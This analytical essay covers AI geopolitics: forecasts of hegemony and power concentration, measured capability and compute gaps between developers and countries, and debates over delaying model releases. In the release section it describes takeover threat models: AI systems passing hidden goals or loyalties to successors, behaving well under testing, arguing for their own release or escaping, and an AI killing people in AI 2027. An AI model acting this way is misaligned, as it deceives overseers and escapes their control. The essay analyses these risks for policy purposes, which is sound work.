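Kokotajlo agreed that a hegemon would be dangerous. But he thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, so he hopes for international coordination instead. Some of Buterin's defences would work however large the gap in AI capability between the two sides, since an air filter stops a germ regardless of who designed the germ. However, the filters would have to be in most buildings before the attack, and an attacker that saw them being installed might choose another weapon. Software defence depends more on the quality of the defender's AI, so a lag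 of several months could be fatal if takeoff were fast.

RAND took a broader approach in 2025, with eight scenarios for how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations. They differ in how centralised the development of AGI is and in whom it strengthens. The United States and its allies gain most in some, a rival gains most in others, and in others governments in general lose control. Testing a policy against the whole set is a good way to check whether it works in only one kind of future. Stockpiling chips for a national project, for example, would help little in a world where small groups could build AGI. The number of scenarios that end well for a country depends on how many of that kind RAND chose to write, so it can't be read as a probability.

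### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies, making decisions as events unfold. Unlike a scenario written in advance, an exercise can include decisions the organisers never considered. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 such exercises before finishing *AI 2027*.

In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games, teams play rival states and technology companies that invest in AI research, make agreements and react to crises. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported what facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. The facilitators found that races to build AI were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their governments. Players often made international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change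 the whole direction of a game.

These patterns fit the exercises MIRI described, in which two sides sabotaged each other's projects and slowed down without stopping. Such exercises are useful evidence that intelligent people in competing roles find cooperation difficult even when they can see the danger, but they don't reliably show how often a real race would end in domination. The organisers decide how quickly AI improves, whether sabotage works and how much advantage a small lead gives. If they make a three-month lead decisive, many games will end with one winner, and running another 43 under the same rules will not test that assumption. Players also risk much less than a president who might lose an election or a war.

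### Seven stories and their odds

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* covers a wider range of outcomes than *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. It groups seven short stories into unipolar, multipolar and catastrophic endings. The first section described three of these stories: a secret project that ends in hegemony, a joint project of the nuclear powers, and a leader that gives up its advantage.

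Two of the others begin when rivals catch a nuclear state secretly trying to gain a decisive advantage. In one, the state offers token concessions, which the other governments accept because they underestimate the danger, and it uses the extra months to gain the advantage. In the other, they demand real concessions and threaten severe consequences, so the state joins a multinational project. To stop a secret project, other governments must therefore discover it, understand what they have found and act quickly. The essay cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and the first foreign inspections. A delay of a few months might be enough for a state to complete a superintelligence project.

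In another multipolar scenario, mutual assured AI malfunction keeps any leading state from getting ahead of the others until they agree on a treaty, which AI systems then enforce. In the catastrophic scenario, a state rushes its secret project, neglects safety and loses control of the resulting AI.

The essay matches the race ending of *AI 2027* with this last story and the slowdown ending with the token concessions. It matches *Situational Awareness* with the secret project that can make arbitrary demands of every other country. That scenario is harsher than Aschenbrenner's own account, in which the United States promises not to attack countries that cooperate, but foreign governments might see little difference because nobody could enforce the promise.

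The essay also gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome, and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1/6, or about 17%, chance of a successful unipolar outcome. In the remaining third of cases, the project aims for a multipolar outcome and avoids catastrophe three times in four, which gives a 25% chance of a successful multipolar outcome. That leaves about a 58% chance of catastrophe. The table separates the catastrophes by the outcome the leading project sought.

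| Aim of the leading project | Chance of this aim | Succeeds | Ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| Several states with power | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Six-sevenths of the risk of catastrophe therefore comes from attempts at dominance. If two-thirds of leading projects tried for a multipolar outcome and one-third for dominance, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 42%. A treaty might reduce the risk by less than this, because governments that cooperate willingly may already be more careful, and a reckless government pressured into signing would not necessarily become as safe.

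Which of the two successful outcomes is more likely also depends on rough guesses. If attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the unipolar outcome would have a 33% chance and would be more likely than the multipolar one. The essay supports its lower figure by arguing that racing leaves little time for safety work, that rivals might attack, and that people might misuse the result. These are reasons to expect attempts at dominance to avoid catastrophe less often than cooperation would, but they do not show that the figure is a quarter.

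Nor is the 25% the chance that a typical country stays sovereign, since the joint project gives states without nuclear weapons no say.

The essay adds a reason to worry about who would win a race for dominance, which is that secrecy favours states that care less about personal freedom. A government can keep a project secret more easily if it is willing to restrict its researchers' movements and communications day and night. Automation could reduce this advantage because only a few people would need to know about the plan, but it would also leave fewer people able to report it.

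### Control by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. This is different from one state becoming dominant, since that state might still answer to millions of voters.

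Most of this risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. The first would threaten the sovereignty of every other state. The second could make a country more powerful abroad while its own citizens lost their say in how it is governed. Routes led by the head of an AI company total only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

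nonplus reached these figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and describes the resulting ranges as wide. Such a model can reveal contradictions between someone's guesses, but it cannot correct an error they all share. The low figure for companies, for instance, depends on governments noticing the danger in time, which Cotra's argument calls into question.

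Specialists disagree on the same point. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, an announcement of Hadshar's profile, mentions that some researchers worry mainly about a company's chief executive taking over the world and others about a head of state. Members of Kokotajlo's team have put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator at anywhere from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. The 8% figure falls within that range, but a tenfold disagreement among a few close colleagues shows how little evidence there is for any of these numbers.

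The announcement also distinguishes people who fear a deliberate seizure of power from those who fear economic forces that enrich a few without anyone planning it. A limit of 25 people suits the first fear better. If 10,000 shareholders owned the whole automated economy and nobody else had any negotiating power, the outcome would not count towards the 23%.

### Why the estimates do not line up

The 17% for a dominant state and the 23% for a tiny ruling group cannot be compared directly, because the 23% applies only if alignment has succeeded. If alignment had a 42% chance of success, the same as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the overall risk of control by a tiny group would be about 10%. This conversion is rough, because the essay mentions human misuse as one source of catastrophe, and people could misuse even an AI that obeys perfectly.

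The two estimates also cover different outcomes. If one democracy dominated the world and its voters kept control of their government, the outcome would be unipolar without a tiny ruling group. Conversely, if the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states jointly directed a superintelligence, nine people might control the future in an outcome that the essay calls multipolar. Neither group of outcomes contains the other, so adding or subtracting the two percentages makes no sense.

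Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. His estimate is more comparable to the essay's 75% chance that an attempt at dominance ends in catastrophe than to its 58% figure, which also includes projects that cooperate and take their time. On that comparison, Christiano's estimate is the more optimistic one.

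*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's paraphrase of another of Christiano's estimates, that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This estimate is about capability. Such a system might never try to overthrow the government, just as a state with a decisive advantage might never use it.

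Surveys of larger groups have usually asked different questions. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure cannot be compared with the 23%, because a person can be extremely concerned about something that has a 5% chance of happening.

About 60 people at a meeting of AI safety specialists estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their average 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question combined these outcomes, so someone who expected a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer as someone who expected everyone to die.

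## Observed gaps between developers and countries, and who has yielded to whom

Every forecast in the previous section depends on how far ahead one developer or country can get and whether its lead keeps growing. Several organisations measure current leads, but nobody can measure leads in a world with superintelligence.

### How long a developer stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then. These later leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, for just over three months.

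A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it sometimes overtakes its own leading model with a new one. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another.

The scores are also so close that the order at the top may partly be luck. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 155.8 to 167.5, overlaps with the ranges for the other three.

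A government that can choose among four similar suppliers has little to fear from any one of them. These figures therefore fit Cotra's description of the present, but they don't contradict her prediction that small leads will matter more after research automation. They also omit some of the AI that would matter most to her argument, because Epoch can only score models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable models. A company's internal lead could therefore be larger than the index shows.

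### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Several of the strongest in 2026 came from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so the lag of open-weight models is also a rough measure of China's lag.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. This method makes the lag look shorter because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

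The choice of test matters a lot for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. On scores alone, its 151.6 is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). However, its uncertainty range extends to 159.3, so the generous test could treat it as level with much newer models.

The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to improve their results on public ones.

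An earlier Epoch study found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is too small to show that followers are failing to keep up, especially since the newer figure covers only five months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has studied the same question, mostly with public tests but also with some material that developers could not have seen. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model, released in June 2026, is about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. When CAISI asked the models to rewrite programs in a different programming language, using problems it had never published, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0%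 for GPT-5.5. All three scored at least 97% on one set of school mathematics problems, so a buyer who looked only at that test would think the gap had closed.

CAISI's tests in the spring also put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the leading American models. A British agency came to similar conclusions, so CAISI's being part of one of the two competing governments is probably not a reason to distrust its results.

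### The lag in cyber attack

A general lag matters less to a state's security than a lag in the skills it needs to defend itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

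AISI first tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second test was a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

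The narrower gap may not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed. GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came closer to the strongest American models than GLM-5.2 did but still trailed them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

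In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, a little higher than AISI's estimate, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened since July.

A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In the same month, Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model used the fix to work out how to attack browsers that did not yet have it, for roughly $1,000 per release.

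### What a lag of months gives other states

Open-weight models give a better fallback to any state that American developers might refuse to serve. If they cut off Brazil tomorrow, it could download a model about as good as the best of four to eight months ago. The original developer cannot change or withdraw a copy that somebody else is running, which AISI lists among the benefits of open weights. The models can also be cheap. At list prices, one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

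The fallback is most useful for hospitals and tax offices, where an older model may be good enough. It is less useful in cyber defence, for the reason Leicht gives, and it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If the Chinese government expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power, it would have good reason to stop them, and middle powers would then lose their alternative to American AI when they most needed it.

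### Who owns the computing power

The gaps in hardware are much larger than the gaps between models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

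The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In another study, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the computing power in the country. Trade records contain traces of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

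A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to find where chips ended up rather than who bought them. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Segal gives 75% and 15% for May 2025, but those figures measure the performance of known chip clusters, so the difference does not show a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that verified data on Chinese clusters give only a lower bound, because little is public.

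On the October figures, the rest of the world shares the remaining 18%. Its governments control less than that, because American companies often build data centres abroad. A host government can tax these data centres or cut off their power, but the chips belong to a foreign company that can refuse to send more.

China is unlikely to catch up in hardware soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 this could fall to about 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the largest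 American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite this shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Reaching a level takes fewer resources when somebody else has already reached it, as Davidson argues about technology in general.

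Copying may help much less once AI systems do the research, because computing power would then determine how many of these systems a country could run at once. If the United States and China had equally good systems but the United States had seven times as many chips, it could run seven times as many. China's current chip shortage could therefore hold it back far more than it has so far.

### Who uses it

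Companies don't always own the AI chips they use, which gives some companies power over others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
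| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI alone used nearly as much computing power as Epoch's smuggling study implies for all of China, roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which was ahead.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or around 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. If the leading developers tried to take it all, someone would have to persuade or force the other users to give up their share.

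OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Anthropic's providers include Google, its competitor, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to both of them. The company in Cotra's scenario would need either its own data centres or providers who did not notice what it was doing. Google comes closest to having its own, since it owns more computing power than any other company and has a leading AI developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own hardware, which would free them from some of these providers.

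Ownership has become more concentrated. The five American companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Does progress already feed on itself?

A lead in AI would grow by itself if better AI let its owner advance faster than others could copy the advances. The most direct evidence that this could be starting is Anthropic's own index, introduced in the first section, which reached 26% in August 2026. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements behind either self-reported result.

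The two findings are compatible. If the automated 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace would require automating half the work. The effect grows quickly near the end, since automating 90% would make research ten times as fast, and 95% twenty times. In practice the automated work also takes time, and the easiest tasks are probably automated first. The small acceleration so far is therefore what one would expect early on, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

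Independent tests measure a narrower ability. Epoch and METR let AI systems program on their own for weeks, rebuilding real software from scratch, some of it tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But researchers also have to decide what to build and run experiments to test whether it works, and the experiments need chips. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and development, and that in 2024 most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than to the final training of models.

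If one company's research were already speeding up enough to leave the others behind, its models should stay at the top of Epoch's index for longer and longer. Leading models have stayed there only briefly, which is evidence against this, at least for public models. The lag figures are less useful because Epoch's four-month estimate ends in May 2026, before Anthropic's index reached 26%.

A slower feedback loop, which is easier to see, runs through money. Better models bring in customers and investors, who pay for more chips, which developers use to build better models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.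 In RAND's model, using income to buy hardware is one way a lead can grow.

Other people can still interrupt this kind of feedback. Customers can switch suppliers, investors can lose confidence, and the developers do not own the factories that make their chips. The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world has. OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to lose this lead in growth within a few years if they come to use most of the world's computing power. They could then grow only as fast as chip production. An intelligence explosion in software alone would avoid this limit, because it would get more out of chips the developer already had.

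### When a government and a developer disagree

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 is the best-known test of who controls AI that a military depends on. Anthropic wanted to limit how the armed forces could use its model Claude, and the two sides disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and frighten other technology companies. He notes that the US military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran at the time.

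Each side had something the other wanted. The Pentagon could damage Anthropic's business and turn to OpenAI or Google, whose models were about as good. But the designation did not remove Claude's limits, and Anthropic could refuse new terms. Segal does not think the dispute settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. The dispute does show that a private company can openly resist its own country's defence ministry, and that the ministry can keep using a product while punishing its maker. If Claude had been years ahead of every other model, the Pentagon would have had much more to lose from the quarrel and a stronger reason to seize the company.

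A formal order worked faster. Anthropic complied almost at once with the export controls of June 2026, although it disputed the reasons for them. It had little choice, since it was an American company, rented nearly all its computing power from other American companies, and earned its money from customers the government also had power over. A company that owned its data centres and no longer needed customers would have fewer reasons to obey.

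The government has asked for much less in its routine dealings with developers. A White House framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk is voluntary, as is the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework covers certain closed models but not, so far, open ones. A company that signs such an agreement accepts some scrutiny but keeps the power to refuse, and the company with the most to hide will reveal the least to a government that relies on consent.

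Developers give government testers more access than the public gets. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without some of their usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This access makes it less likely that a breakthrough will take officials completely by surprise. But it only helps if developers hand over their strongest systems, which a company planning to overpower its government would not do.

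The European Union can impose rules on AI developers without their consent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Union has no leading developer, so its leverage comes from its market. A developer will pay the fine or change its model as long as selling in Europe is worth more than the cost of obeying. The Commission would lose this leverage, in the same way that workers lose theirs, over a company that had better uses for its computing power than serving Europeans.

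### When the developer is in another country

American and British officials have much less power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their first results, which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from developing attacks on software. The agencies could warn defenders, but they could not order Moonshot to delay publishing the weights. AISI notes that once weights are public, nobody can monitor every user, ban an attacker or withdraw the model.

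Chinese officials have no such power over American developers either, and the two governments put pressure on each other mainly through chips. The United States wants to keep the best chips out of China. After it tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power. But by April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200, according to Epoch AI.

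Neither government has won this contest. The United States got its largest company, Nvidia, to obey the controls, but it has not stopped smugglers from reselling Nvidia's chips, and the H200 plans show that the American position can soften. China has made no visible concession on AI to get chips, but it has had to build its industry with far fewer of them. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock. The two governments have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which could eventually lead to inspections but does not oblige either side to stop anything.

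Export controls are far milder than the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. They show that Washington will accept some commercial losses to slow China down, which makes it harder to believe that a government would ignore a rival close to a decisive advantage. But they provide little evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would risk a war, because neither has yet believed that its independence was at stake.

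### A company that had to defend itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. The incident is a small version of the situation that worries Cotra, but Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI's models for its defense because a Chinese company had published one that was good enough to help.

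Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated and does not want companies to publish models with dangerous abilities. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer.

The case supports Thompson's view that wide access to AI makes people safer, but only while the defender's model is just a few months behind at the present pace of progress. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best models of early 2026 on AISI's short tasks, and it was already much worse than the strongest American models at breaking into networks. If AI made research twenty times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than six years of progress at today's pace. Using a Chinese open-weight model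 against the leader's would then be like using a model from before ChatGPT against GPT-5.5.

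## Whether slower releases spread power or concentrate it

Hugging Face could defend itself because another company had published a model good enough for the job. How far defenders lag behind attackers depends partly on when developers release new models to the public. In 2026 developers and the US government held back several models, usually citing safety. Supporters think the delays give defenders time to prepare, while critics think the delays leave the most capable AI with the few people who build it.

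### Three policies and the gaps they leave

People often describe quite different policies as slowing AI down. A developer can delay public release, using a finished model itself before selling it. It can restrict internal use, so that its own staff, or at least its AI researchers, also have to wait. Or it can slow development of the next model. Delaying release widens the gap between the developer and the public, while the other two policies tend to narrow that gap.

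If capability grows at a steady rate, the internal-public gap is

gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The delay is the time between when the developer starts using a model and when the public can use one equally good. The doubling time is how long capability takes to double. If both are four months, the developer will have a model twice as capable as the public's when the delay ends.

| Delay before public release | Capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
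|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose a developer starts with a four-month delay and a four-month doubling time, which makes the gap twofold. Holding each model back for another four months would widen the gap to fourfold. Halving the speed of development instead would narrow it to a factor of about 1.4. If the developer's own staff had to wait as long as the public, there would be no gap, however long the wait.

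One way to measure AI capability is by the length of the tasks it can complete with about a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an article by Acharya and Delaney, put the doubling time at roughly seven months. At that pace, a four-month release delay would mean the developer's AI could do tasks about 1.5 times as long as the public's could. When the public got an AI that could do two-hour tasks, the developer would have one that could do three-hour tasks.

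The gap can also grow without any change in release policy. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in late 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI assistance. Doubling the speed of progress squares the gap, so a gap of 1.5 would become about 2.2, and a gap of 4 would become 16.

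These figures describe one developer. A delay by one company hardly affects the public if a competitor sells an equally good model. The leading developers have recently been close in capability, so everyone else would fall far behind only if several of them delayed, or if one with a large lead did.

### Why a check at release may come too late

Safety tests for AI have mostly taken place just before release, as they do for cars and medicines. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this timing suits products that mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful AI system can also harm outsiders before it is released. Spies might steal it, employees might secretly misuse it, or it might pursue its own goals while working for the company. METR still considers pre-release tests necessary because they can prevent crimes by customers, but it wants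 developers to check for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a system widely.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why the best AI systems might never reach the public. An AI that can do research automates the work of a company's scarcest and most valuable staff. The company furthest ahead has the most to gain from this, and selling the system would give its competitors the same help. Outsiders might not know the system existed. In its summary of the report, Apollo Research (2025) warns that such a company's capabilities could eventually rival those of sovereign states without any democratic checks, and that a few people inside it might use them to stage a coup.

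*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, builds on these concerns. AI Futures Notes belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The essay begins with a cycle in which a developer uses an AI system internally to design a better one, then releases the better one to the public. If the new system wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise it helps design the next system, and the cycle repeats. Since the takeover in this story follows a public release, it seems natural to test each system thoroughly and delay its release until it is safe.

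But by then the system's goals are already in place. The AI that designed it could have passed on its own goals, or loyalty to a few people in the company. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the company's leaders and the government already defer to the disloyal successor by December 2027. By the time the successor starts killing people in 2030, it is far too late to prevent this by withholding a release.

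AI Futures Notes also doubts that a company could recognise a system capable of taking over and keep it locked up. The system might behave well in every test, win the political argument about its own release, or escape. Someone might steal it and release it. Even if none of this happened, any company or government in a race would be tempted to use the system because it would be so useful.

Meanwhile, officials and voters would learn late what AI could do and have less time to respond. Fewer people would have the strongest systems, and outside researchers could not study them or use them to make AI safer. AI Futures Notes argues that giving access only to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It also favors giving the public any model that comes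 close to automating AI research before the company's own researchers get it. This goes further than Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally.

After a public release, millions of users would soon notice if a model often lied or broke things, but they might never notice a hidden loyalty, because a well-designed one would not show until its owner needed it. Release would at least mean that other people had equally strong AI by then, provided that their copies did not share the loyalty.

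### Three objections to early release

AI Futures Notes discusses several reasons its view might be wrong, beginning with misuse. It argues that delays reduce misuse in the near term and have an unclear effect in the medium term. In the long term they probably increase it, because gradual releases teach society what to expect and let more people work on defences. The balance may also differ between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can make a public model refuse to help with biological attacks without depriving many defenders of its help.

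A developer could instead try to keep public models permanently well behind, so that defenders with early access always had the advantage. AI Futures Notes accepts that this might be the best way to prevent catastrophic misuse for some time. But it would cost a lot of revenue, and it would have to continue without a lapse, because if public models suddenly jumped ahead, society would have had no practice with anything similar.

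According to the essay, the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it would speed up rivals' research. Other developers could use a released model in their own work or train new models on its outputs. Dangerous AI would then arrive sooner, and the leader's lead would shrink. Someone who mainly fears domination by one company would welcome a shorter lead, because it would make the leader less likely to outgrow everyone else. But it would also leave the leader less time to make its systems safe before a rival caught up.

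Developers can try to separate the two effects. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on its use for AI research, according to Fortune (2026). Under such restrictions, the public can use a model to write software or study law, but only its developer can use all of its abilities to build a better one. The gap between what the developer and the public can use then looks small to most customers, but it remains large in AI research, the work that would most widen the developer's lead.

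A delayed release might also be a first step towards slower development. AI Futures Notes says this is quite possible, but that people with this aim should admit it, at least to themselves. A government that has learned to block a product launch may find it easier to block a training run later, or it may decide that it has already dealt with the problem.

Several laws could have the effect AI Futures Notes warns about. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. If the report takes two months, the developer goes on using the model during that time while the public waits. Stix and colleagues are more hopeful about existing law. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could cover more than public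 or commercial release. A regulator would still have to adopt that reading and find out which models a company was using.

### What defenders and thieves do during a delay

Acharya and Delaney, in AI Frontiers, call the time before release an "adaptation buffer", when security firms could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. There seem to be many flaws to repair. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

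If other organisations have similar numbers of flaws, early access is very valuable and having to wait is dangerous. Suppose attackers will obtain an equally capable model in six months, and a hospital needs four months with the model to find and fix its worst flaws. If the hospital gets the model now, it will finish two months before the attackers get theirs. If it has to wait five months for public release, it will finish three months after they do. A longer delay would protect this hospital only if it also slowed the attackers.

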